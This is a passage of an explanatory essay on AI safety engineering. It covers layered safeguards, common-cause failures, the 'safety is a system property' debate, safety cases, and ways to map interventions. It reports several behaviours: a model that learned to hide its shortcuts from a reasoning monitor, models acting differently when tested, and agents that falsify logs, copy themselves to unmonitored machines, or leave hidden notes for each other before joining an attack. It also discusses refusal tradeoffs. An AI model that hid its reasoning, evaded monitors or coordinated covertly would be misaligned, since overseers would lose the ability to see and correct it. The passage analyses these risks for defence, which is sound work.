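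Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Three things changed during training:

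- Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Adding the penalty to the model's training had reduced what a monitor outside the model could see, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

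Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process could not see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty stopped the mentions in the other run. Google cites this episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

One small run can't show how often this happens, and earlier results are mixed. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, models learned to disguise their reasoning in some experiments, but it stayed readable in others despite similar pressure. OpenAI found that using a monitor's verdicts in training could improve a model's behaviour when the pressure was low. But Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that models learned to hide their intentions under enough pressure.

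A company could also weaken its monitor while pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties as something that could make reasoning harder to monitor, because they encourage a model to compress what it writes. A team that wanted cheaper answers might introduce such a penalty without consulting the people who run the monitor.

### What layering still achieves

Overlapping layers can still be worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces risk whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. Even Yang's two overlapping judges cut the share of missed actions from 10.5% to 5.2%, and only two of the 560 actions got past the fixed rules and all four judges.

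The example of the coding agent's filter and engineer shows how a company might decide what to improve next. The third check in the table misses 10% of cases independently, but the common cause makes it fail too.

| Protections | Dangerous changes that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Filter alone | 11.8% |
| Filter and engineer | 2.5% |
| Filter, engineer and third check | 2.0% |
| Filter and engineer, with the common cause cut from 2% of cases to 1% | 1.5% |
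| Filter and engineer, with no common cause | 0.5% |

Adding the engineer helps a great deal. After that, halving the common cause helps the company more than adding the third check. If hidden files are the problem, the company could make the review page show them. Adding more checks that skip the same files could never get the company below 2%.

Reliability engineers allow for common causes in their calculations. One method uses a beta factor, an estimate of the share of a part's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backups. If a tenth of the reactor pump failures in the earlier fault tree come from a cause that stops both pumps, such as a loss of power, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in a million.

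More layers also bring more false alarms. If two filters each independently block 5% of harmless changes, together they will block nearly 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards separately and predicted from the results that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Engineers who get many false alarms may start to approve changes without reading them, which would weaken another layer.

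For fairly common failures, a company can measure the overlap directly. If it tested the filter and the engineer on 1,000 dangerous changes, it would expect about 25 to get past both with the common cause and about five without it. It might also choose its checks using research such as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which offers a way to predict which pairs of models will tend to fail together.

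If protections should fail together only once in a million cases, nobody can run enough tests to confirm that rate, so a company has to reason about what could defeat each protection. Dung and Mai tried this for seven ways of making a model safe and seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that five of the conditions threaten all three of the cheapest methods, which train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on supervision from a weaker model. One of these five conditions is that the model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

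Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, seemed to complement each other better. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, while representation engineering directly adjusts a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai listed only one condition that would clearly make both fail, which is that the model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously from it. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurement.

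They advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different circumstances from the leading ones, even if those techniques are less reliable alone. Suppose a first check misses 10% of dangerous cases. A second check that misses only 5% of all dangerous cases, but 40% of those the first check misses, would leave 4% undetected. A less reliable second check that misses 15% of dangerous cases, whether or not the first check catches them, would leave only 1.5% undetected.

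## When is the trained model the right thing to make safe?

The filter and the engineer in the last example act only after the coding agent has written a dangerous change. Developers also try to train models that don't write such changes. Some researchers think this work gets too much attention, and two of them say it should stop. Others reply that certain dangers come from the model itself and are present in every system that uses it.

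### An email that looks the same either way

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about AI safety by looking only at a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the model that wrote it never sees the harmful web page or attachment. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

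The same problem comes up with disinformation and bioterrorism. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could have it summarise true news stories and then add misleading context themselves. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their claim mainly about misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework. They think it also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and biased outputs. They agree that it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice.

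They also make exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as sexual images of children or memorised copyrighted text. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but removed this example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still think refusing to make any nude images is a reasonable tradeoff, unlike refusing to write any emails.

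They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They would keep red teaming, but use it for early warning of what attackers can do with the newest models. They would have outsiders lead it, because a company has little reason to prove that its product helps hackers if it can't fix the problem.

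### The limit on a model that sees only the request

Suppose that harmless and harmful requests look identical to a model, and that a share *p* of them is harmful. If the model always helps, it makes a mistake on *p* of the requests. If it always refuses, it makes a mistake on 1 − *p*. Refusing a random share *r* of requests doesn't help, because the error rate is then:

*r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*p*

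This always lies between *p* and 1 − *p*. Training cannot get the error rate below the smaller of the two, because the model has nothing to learn from.

But some mistakes are much worse than others. The numbers in the next table are invented, and refusing one harmless request has a severity of 1.

| Request | Share that is harmful | Damage from helping with a harmful request | Average cost per request if the model always helps | Average cost per request if it always refuses |
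|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business email | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | About 1 |
| A detailed question about a dangerous virus | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | About 1 |

The model should help with the email and refuse the virus question, even though almost everyone who asks about the virus has a good reason. Refusal training is therefore still useful despite the limit on accuracy, but the limit means that refusal works best when the possible damage is enormous or when refusing does little harm, as with nude images.

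Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that refusing all bioengineering questions would greatly hinder legitimate research. A developer would have to find a narrower group of questions that are useful for making weapons and less important to other scientists. The damage figure should also count only the harm the model adds beyond what the attacker could already do, which they call marginal risk.

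### What changes when the model can see more

A coding agent can read a user's files, and an online service can keep a record of each account. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that an account that has made hundreds of queries is much easier to judge than a single query.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a warning sign in the account's history appears with 80% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. In the last column, helping with a harmful request counts as ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

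| Policy | Harmful requests helped | Harmless requests refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Refuse requests with the warning sign | 20 | 198 | 398 |

Refusing every request with the warning sign reduces the total harm from mistakes by about 60% compared with helping everyone. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, though, it would do more harm than helping everyone, because it would lead to 218 mistakes instead of 100. The service could also have a person review the 278 flagged requests before refusing any.

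These benefits depend on information that users can't easily fake. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety systems usually infer context from the request, so an attacker can invent a respectable reason. It proposes checking who users are, for instance by confirming that they belong to a research institution, along with checking the content.

Agents weaken the phishing example in another way. The criminal in that example needs the model only for the email. Someone who wants an agent to choose the victim, write the email, take over the account and copy the data has to show it most of the plan, which gives the model more evidence that it is being used in an attack.

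A careful criminal could still divide the work among several models, or lie about what it is for. Models can also misread their situation, as in the 2026 security tests, when they treated real organisations as part of an exercise. Even so, an agent's judgement can do more to prevent misuse than a chatbot's could in 2024, if the system around it supplies accurate information.

### The case for giving up on safe models

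Dobbe goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Safety engineers begin with a particular use, decide what must not happen, and work out what each part has to do. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so engineers have nothing to derive its requirements from.

This stems from a problem that Dobbe, following Leveson, calls the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the limits that physical materials place on what engineers can build, so developers keep adding functions, then add patches when something goes wrong, until nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe sees large generative models as the extreme case, and thinks that for many safety-critical uses it may make more sense to build a simpler model or not use AI at all.

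This is good advice for a hospital alarm that does one job, but it is harder to apply to a coding agent, which companies buy because it can do many different jobs. The word "oxymoron" is also less decisive than it seems. If safety belongs only to whole systems, then no component can be safe, whether it is an AI model or a bolt, but engineers still have to decide how much effort to spend on making better bolts.

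In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They say that engineers should stop trying and instead treat AI components as untrusted, checking them from outside while they run. In a self-driving car, for example, conventional software whose workings engineers fully understand could guard some of the AI components.

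Their case is strongest when a system has a specific purpose, because engineers can then list the possible harms and work out how dependable each part must be. They acknowledge that this is difficult for a general agent that does office work or programming, since correct results are hard to define. They also expect that checking an AI's work will often take more AI, and they want the checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. Somebody would have to train and test those checkers, which is still work on models. The paper also calls internal tuning "welcome and necessary", which fits poorly with its advice to stop aligning models.

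The advice also depends on a forecast. Bloomfield and Rushby regard threats from superintelligent AI as remote and focus on systems slightly more powerful than those of 2025. The case for relying only on outside checks weakens if more capable models try to get around them.

Kroll and colleagues are less opposed to work on models. They classify better benchmarks as attempts to make a component more reliable, alignment as a way of demanding more from it, and red teaming as a search for failures that people already know about. They want analysts to judge this work by what it contributes to the whole system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason for this approach: an agent with a well-aligned model can still become unsafe through its tools, its memory or the loop that keeps it working.

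Kroll and colleagues also reject treating AI itself as a possible disaster, because they think this view draws attention away from how risks arise in real systems. But one of their own principles, that removing a hazard from a design is better than controlling it, can support work on the model. A model that never learned how to make a particular weapon can't explain it to anyone, regardless of the filters around the model. In this case, changing the model is the kind of inherently safe design that systems engineers prefer.

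### Finding a fault in use and repairing it in the model

Changing the model may be the best way to repair a fault even if the fault becomes visible only when people use the system. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped decide which patients in the United States should get extra care. The developers trained it to predict health costs as a substitute for how ill people were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The cause was an inequality in society, but the developers could have reduced the harm by training the model to predict something else.

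Epic's tool for predicting sepsis is a similar case. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Relying on that input can make a tool look accurate, but the tool is then of little use to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Hospitals could have turned off some of the alarms but could not have made the tool detect the cases it missed.

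The legal writer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with an essay called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe mainly argues that changing the model directly can sometimes improve safety. Other measures belong in the surrounding system, and a blanket rule in favour of either is unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. O'Keefe writes about where to act, while Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about what anyone can learn about safety from a model alone. Both claims can be true, as the sepsis tool shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* also accepts many criticisms of model-centred rules, but adds that people lack a good framework for comparing action on data, models, applications and policies.

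### One set of weights in many systems

A developer may supply the same model to thousands of companies. Suppose 1,000 of them use a model with a dangerous flaw, and each company's safeguards have a 95% chance of containing it. About 50 companies would remain exposed. Repairing the model would protect all 1,000, including those that never knew about the flaw. Nearly all the widely used agents in the AI Agent Index run on models from three families, so such repairs could reach a large part of the market.

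But the developer can't foresee every use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a motor for electric cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, one to the back axle only, or one to the back axle and one to each front wheel. A failure would have different effects in each design. In their experience, analysing the motor for every possible design is harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

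Because a model is reused in many systems, it makes sense to fix faults in the model itself if they would matter almost anywhere, such as a tendency to invent test results. Reuse is a weak reason, though, to think that a developer can approve a model once on behalf of all its users.

### When there is no system to control

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Users can then leave out the filters, monitoring and account checks, and the developer can't restore those protections or recall every copy. The only protections it can supply with the model are those built into the weights.

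Even safeguards trained into an open model may not last, because users can retrain it. Training a model to stop refusing is generally easier than teaching it dangerous knowledge it never had, so developers of open models have a particular reason to filter their training data. Filtering protects against misuse only to the extent that the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere, since a model that can search the web or read a textbook may recover some of it.

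Some system-level defences still work after a model is openly released. An email scanner, for example, works the same way whether a criminal wrote the email with an open or a closed model. But open release removes protections such as query review and account suspension, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a notable advantage of closed models. They cite joint work that found little added risk from open models in the automated discovery of security flaws, but substantial added risk from sexual images made without consent. The cybersecurity finding dates from 2024 and would need checking again for models that can break into real organisations.

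### Danger before anyone deploys the model

Rules for cars or medicines mostly assume that a product becomes dangerous to the public when people start using it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that this approach doesn't work for advanced AI, because developers can't reliably tell from tests how a finished model will behave in use, and because a capable model might do harm while they are still building or testing it.

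To illustrate the trouble with tests, Korzekwa describes an experiment on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. This worked at first, but then copying rates began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it. They had no intentions, but selection still favoured programs that behaved differently when tested.

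In 2023, the danger during development was mostly a prediction, but the 2026 security tests have since led to real incidents. The argument still doesn't clearly favour the model over the system, because a laboratory is also a system, with computers, permissions, contractors and managers, and Anthropic concluded that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. Danger before release is a reason to start the hazard analysis earlier and to include the place where the model is built.

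### A model that works against its safeguards

Most systems-safety methods, including FRAM, deal with accidents that happen despite people's efforts to avoid them. Kroll and colleagues similarly advise analysts to assume that the people in a system generally act in good faith. A capable model with aims of its own might not fit this assumption.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on loss of control, takes its title and much of its approach from Leveson's book. Its author, who modelled such risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute, agrees that safety is a property of systems but adds that AI can "act back" on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. An agent could falsify the logs its operators read, copy itself to a computer they don't monitor, or help to weaken the regulators above them. If AI takes over more research, fewer employees will be able to notice and report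 problems. The problem then starts to resemble security engineering, in which a defender has to expect an intelligent opponent.

A simple calculation shows the difference an opponent makes. Suppose that 1% of the possible routes around a company's safeguards are open.

| What happens | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|
| An accident takes one route at random | 1% |
| A model tries 100 routes at random, and nobody notices the failures | 63% |
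| A model keeps trying, but each failure has a 50% chance of getting it shut down | 2% |
| The same, but the model is skilled enough to pick an open route one time in five | 33% |

Monitoring makes a great difference in this example, but much less of one against a skilled model. The overall chance of harm also depends on whether the model tries in the first place:

P(harm) = P(model tries) × P(it gets through, given that it tries)

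Alignment training is meant to reduce the first term, while monitoring and restricted access reduce the second. Google DeepMind's two lines of defence follow the same division. A company can't safely rely on alignment training alone, because a model that behaves well in tests might do so for the same reason Ofria's organisms did. Nor can it rely only on monitoring and restricted access if models are getting better at finding open routes.

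Systems methods can represent a model of this kind. In their use of STPA, Barrett and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that flags conversations for its operators. The agent seems to be working correctly, but it has come to prioritize privacy over flagging and leaves out cases where a flag would identify someone. STPA can therefore lead an analyst to consider this possibility, but finding out whether a particular model behaves this way requires testing or examining the model.

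*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, asks whether a badly specified goal is a hazard by itself or only when the AI is also superintelligent and scheming. Under Leveson's definition of a hazard, the goal is only a possible cause. The hazard would be an agent with that goal, enough skill to pursue it, and access to something important. The agent needn't be superintelligent, since one with ordinary skills and too much access could still do a great deal of damage.

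### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues take a middle position. They use "upstream" safety for work on general models, such as testing whether a model could help make a weapon, and "downstream" safety for analyzing a product in the setting where people use it. They argue that downstream analysis is essential because the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and a factory. It must limit its force when it touches frail people in the care home, while the most important protection in the factory may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance begins.

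McDermid and colleagues still see a reason to study some model abilities separately. Aircraft engineers give special attention to "particular risks", single failures with far-reaching effects. If an engine breaks apart, for instance, the fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the ability to automate cyberattacks or acquire computing resources is a risk of this type. Someone who analysed only one product at a time could miss an effect that reached many products at once.

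One proposal is for upstream teams to describe the general ways a model can go wrong, and for downstream teams to work out what each would mean in a particular product. For example, a model may do worse in conditions unlike those in its training data. If a car learned to drive in France and will be used in Germany, engineers would ask whether German road signs look different, mean the same things and are large enough for the car to recognise at the same distance. The results would go into linked safety arguments, one about the model and one about the system. Regulators could divide the work similarly, with a national AI regulator studying general models and existing agencies covering ships, hospitals or cars.

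This is a research plan, and McDermid and colleagues call its central idea, classifying a model's deviations, speculative. The plan also relies on upstream teams telling downstream teams what they know. A company that buys a coding agent can't retrain the model, and the model's developer can't see which files the company lets the agent change, so each needs information from the other to assess the combination.

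### Which argument holds for which risk

| Type of risk | Where the stronger case lies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through requests that look ordinary, such as phishing emails | System | The model can't see what makes the request harmful |
| Misuse of an agent for a whole attack | Both | The model sees much of the plan, but users can split it up or lie about it |
| Content with no acceptable use, such as sexual images of children | Model | More context would not change the right answer |
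| Rare misuse that could kill very large numbers of people | Model, with verified access for people who need it | One mistake could outweigh many unnecessary refusals |
| Misuse of openly released weights | Model for the developer, wider defences for everyone else | Users can remove whatever surrounds the model |
| Mistakes and bias in a particular use | System for finding them, often the model for repairing them | The effects depend on who uses the AI and how |
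| Harm during development and testing | System, with the laboratory included | Isolation and permissions limit what an unreleased model can reach |
| A model with aims of its own | Both | Training affects whether it tries, and safeguards affect whether it succeeds |
| Gradual changes in society, such as people relying on AI for more and more decisions | System, in the widest sense | Repairing one model would not prevent them |

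Two of these answers could change as methods improve. If services could reliably verify who their users are, they could give biologists more help without giving it to everyone. Refusal training would then matter less for severe misuse of closed models, though just as much for open ones. If researchers could reliably detect a model's aims from its internal activity, developers could loosen some of the restrictions on models they found trustworthy. Until then, a company that gives a capable agent write access to its codebase has reason to plan for the possibility that the agent's training has failed.

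## How could one map show both components and interactions?

If some risks call for work on the model and others for work on its surroundings, a map has to include both and show how they affect each other. Four designs might do this: a list of components with outer layers added, a control structure with interventions attached, a table with a row for each hazard, and a set of smaller systems placed inside larger ones.

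One way to compare them is to try to fit the same material into each. The material here is the eight interventions on the coding agent and three hazards:

- A test environment has an internet connection that nobody intended, as in Anthropic's security tests.
- An oversight team stops the agent only after it has done damage.
- A training penalty teaches a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning, so a monitor no longer sees them. Dragan and Popa described a small run for which Google applied such a penalty by accident, while developing Gemini 4 Argon.

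### Adding outer layers

Ziosi and colleagues arrange protective measures in four layers: data, model, system and ecosystem. The ecosystem layer includes documentation and reports of serious incidents. The order follows a safety engineering rule that changes to a product are more dependable than guards added to it, and guards are more dependable than instructions that people may ignore. The rule may hold only partly for AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering training data can keep a model from learning complex science but does less to remove simple tendencies such as toxicity.

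Human code review has no obvious place in these layers. Ziosi and colleagues discuss halting a deployment in a separate chapter on which risks to accept. A fifth layer for the organisation would hold both code review and halting a deployment, so all eight interventions would have a place.

The hazards are harder to fit on one map. Lu and Bengio list the failures behind several 2026 incidents and label each one model-level, system-level or both. Anthropic's tests appear under several of them. The open connection, the weak passwords on the systems the agents entered and the late discovery are labelled system-level, while the failure to stop when a target looked real is labelled both. Lu and Bengio explain that a label gives the main location of a failure and doesn't rule out other causes. Their table therefore shows that several failures occurred, but not how they depended on one another.

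A stop that comes too late is even harder to map. The agent's speed belongs in one layer and the slow approval in another. The hazard is that approval takes longer than the agent needs to do damage, and neither layer includes that comparison.

### Attaching interventions to a control structure

A control structure shows the authority to halt as a command and incident reporting as a feedback channel. An analyst can easily place a late stop on it by marking the stop command as mistimed, and can then check the feedback channel for the cause.

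The diagram can also show that an intervention is incomplete. In Carlucci and colleagues' table of control relationships, employees can report odd behaviour, but they have no channel for learning what happened next. The power to pause a model has neither a named holder nor a feedback channel. A layered map would show both interventions as present.

That table covers a company using a finished model, so it has no row for data filtering or safety training. Leveson's control structures also have a side for development, which is worth drawing because training shapes what the model writes, and the monitor relies on that writing for feedback. With both on one diagram, an analyst could see that the training penalty on the model's reasoning might deprive the monitor of useful feedback. Separate diagrams drawn by the training and monitoring teams would not show this problem.

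### Giving each hazard a row

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* includes a safety argument that resembles a table of hazards. The argument's top-level goal is that an advanced AI system does not cause a catastrophe. One branch below this goal covers help with weapons of mass destruction, and another covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch lists controls for development, deployment and post-deployment.

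The columns could instead be the places where someone can act:

| Hazard | Model | Technical system | People and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment open to the internet | Safety training that makes the model stop if a target may be real | Tool permissions that limit which addresses the agent can reach | Someone checks the isolation before each test |
| Stop command comes too late | Training to pause at set points in a long task | Output filter that holds risky commands until a person answers | Code review before changes go live; one named person who can halt the agent without further approval |
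| Training penalty blinds the monitor | No penalties on written reasoning | A second monitor that checks actions | The monitoring team approves changes to training |

Five of the eight interventions appear in the table. Capability tests would need a row for outdated safeguards, and data filtering would need one for misuse. Incident reporting could help with every hazard, which makes it easy to forget. None of the eight deals directly with the training penalty, so every entry in that row is new. A company that had funded all eight would find this gap by filling in the table.

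Another set of columns could come from Carlucci and colleagues, who write three requirements for each hazard: prevent it, correct it if it arises, and recover if it has caused a loss. One of their hazards is an agent that works faster than its overseers can respond. Prevention requires oversight to be faster than any action that affects safety. If oversight falls behind, the company must slow the agent or hold back its output. After a loss, the company must halt the agent, audit what it did and repair the damage.

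### Placing systems inside systems

Lu and Bengio propose an architecture in which the system's boundary can move. Supervisory models, conventional software and independent checks form a harness around the model or agent inside that boundary. The harness assesses each important action before it takes effect, and can then allow the action, request a new plan, or refer the decision to a person. Once people have good evidence that the model or agent and its harness are safe together, the two can become a single component in a larger system.

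A map of the coding agent would place the model inside the agent and the agent inside the company. All eight interventions would have a place on it. The open connection and the training penalty would go where levels meet, provided that the map shows the assumptions made at each level about the others. For example, Anthropic assumed in its tests that the agent could not reach the internet, and a monitor that reads reasoning relies on the model writing down what it is doing.

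The design is weaker when a connection links components at the same level. Lu and Bengio describe security tests at OpenAI in which agents in separate sessions were supposed to work alone. The sessions shared a service for installing software, and the agents found they could leave each other notes there. Some 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On a nested map, each session would be a separate box containing the same harmless-looking service. A control structure could show the link, but only if someone drew the shared service once and connected every session to it.

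Safe parts can make an unsafe whole even without a hidden channel, as Franco and Gershenson proved. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a very small example, in which a forbidden result requires two abilities and each of two agents has one of them. For instance, one agent might be able to read customer records and another to publish web pages, so they could publish the records together but not alone.

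Spera also examined 900 records of AI using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step with more than one prerequisite. Such combinations are therefore common, though most are probably harmless. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on a method for checking them. If people list which abilities combine and which results they forbid, a program can quickly work out what a group of agents could reach. A nested map would need such a check at every join, because something labeled "safe" at one level isn't necessarily safe at the next.

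### The same material in all four designs

| Item | Layered map | Control structure | Hazard table | Nested map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Data | Command, if the diagram includes training | Nowhere, without a row for misuse | Model |
| Safety training | Model | Command, if the diagram includes training | Open connection | Model |
| Capability tests | Twice: model and technical system | Feedback | Nowhere, without a row for outdated safeguards | Twice: model and agent |
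| Output filter | Technical system | Twice: it blocks commands and sends alerts | Late stop | Agent |
| Tool permissions | Technical system | Command | Open connection | Agent |
| Human code review | Organisation | Command | Late stop | Company |
| Incident reporting | Twice: organisation and ecosystem | Feedback | Could go in every row | Company |
| Authority to halt | Organisation | Command | Late stop | Company |
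| Open internet connection | Several layers | Link between the company and the test environment | Its own row | Join between the agent and its surroundings |
| Late stop command | Nowhere as a whole | The stop command | Its own row | Company, if it sets a time limit |
| Training penalty | Nowhere as a whole | Where training and the monitor meet, if the diagram includes training | Its own row | Join between the model and the monitor |

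The layered map handles the interventions well but the hazards badly. The hazard table has a place for all three hazards only because someone had already listed them.

A measure can reasonably fit two categories. A capability test, for example, provides information about both the model and the scaffold used to run it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept such overlaps in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and intend the categories in their scheme as different ways of looking at an argument. Overlaps cause more trouble for someone who wants to count measures or divide a budget.

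### What the richer maps cost

A control structure describes one deployment. Carlucci and colleagues needed 21 control relationships for a single generic company, and asking about four types of unsafe command in each would mean 84 questions. They kept their models simple because full ones would have been too dense for their purpose. A research funder who wanted to cover hospitals, banks and coding companies would need many such diagrams, and would then have to work out which problems the organizations shared.

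Software can do some of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that starts from a short description of a system and its commands. A conventional program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and a language model fills in the slots. This makes an analyst less likely to skip a question, but the description may still be wrong. If a company forgot to mention its test supplier, the analysis could look complete and still leave the supplier out.

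What a hazard table includes depends on who writes it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. Other industries keep a hazard log, a running record of known hazards that can be linked to the actions people must take to address them. A log helps a company remember the hazards it has found, but it doesn't include those nobody has identified.

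All three richer designs need frequent revision. Replacing the coding agent's model changes nothing on a layered map, because the new model's safety training belongs in the same layer. On the other maps, someone has to check whether every command still arrives in time, whether the entries in each row still work, and whether each level's assumptions still hold. An out-of-date control structure may be worse than none if people trust it.

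### The case for keeping maps simple

People who draw layered maps can reply that they are sorting research by skill and method and never meant to analyse hazards. Ziosi and colleagues' map does this sorting well, and a funder or student can use it immediately because it lists who is best placed to work on each open problem. For data filtering, it lists developers' data teams and outside evaluators, among others, and for incident reporting, it lists regulators, standards bodies and the people who run incident databases.

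A table organized by hazard would list the same work in several places. If each of the 831 measures in the MIT inventory helped with three hazards, the table would have 2,493 entries, and a specialist in data filtering would have to search all of them for the relevant ones.

This is a good defence of a map used to choose research, but it doesn't help a company that cites a measure in every layer as evidence that its deployment is safe. A modest compromise would be to keep the simple map for the field and add a short list of known interactions, each linked to the entries it involves. The training penalty would then link safety training to monitoring, and a researcher who looked up either would find a warning about the other. Each company would still need its own control structure or hazard table.

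### Joining evidence about a model to a claim about a system

A company also needs a way to use a model's test results when it judges a whole deployment, and safety cases can provide one. Lee and colleagues divide safety cases into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

Suppose the company claims that fewer than one in 1,000 of the coding agent's tasks puts a dangerous change into live software. Tests show that the model writes a dangerous change in 1% of tasks, and that the filter and the engineer together miss 2.5% of those changes. The argument combines the two results:

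0.01 × 0.025 = 0.00025, or one task in 4,000

The claim holds, as long as the tests resemble real work. Now the company installs a new model that writes dangerous changes in only 0.5% of tasks, but its changes are subtler, and the filter and the engineer miss 25% of them:

0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125, or one task in 800

The model did better on its own test, but the claim about the system is now false. Because the safety case sets out both numbers, the company knows it must measure the second one again whenever it changes the model.

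In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a link for an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They used Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming to cover the model, but did not carry over its justification for oversight. They also examined three problems of timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the AI's abilities while the claim was supposed to hold, and code already inside robots the company had sold, which would remain there even if the agent were halted. They conclude that customers would benefit from safety cases written for the model as a component, which AI developers do not currently supply.

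A safety case for a single component would need to specify exactly what it covers and when it stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that an inability claim rules out, since situational awareness, for example, also makes an AI more useful. The reviewers want each case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. They also recommend that developers describe where people will use the model, possibly using a control structure.

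*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases that begin only when a model is ready for release. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and test flights provide only part of the evidence for their safety. A safety case that covered training could require developers not to penalise the model's written reasoning, whereas one that began at release might just assume that the monitor could read it.

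Safety cases, like hazard tables, can address only dangers that people have thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the method suits mature technology and may give false confidence when risks are numerous or hard to model. A safety case also depends on the company knowing which model it is running. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update a model without notice, so a company that relies on a component case would need a contract requiring the supplier to announce each change.
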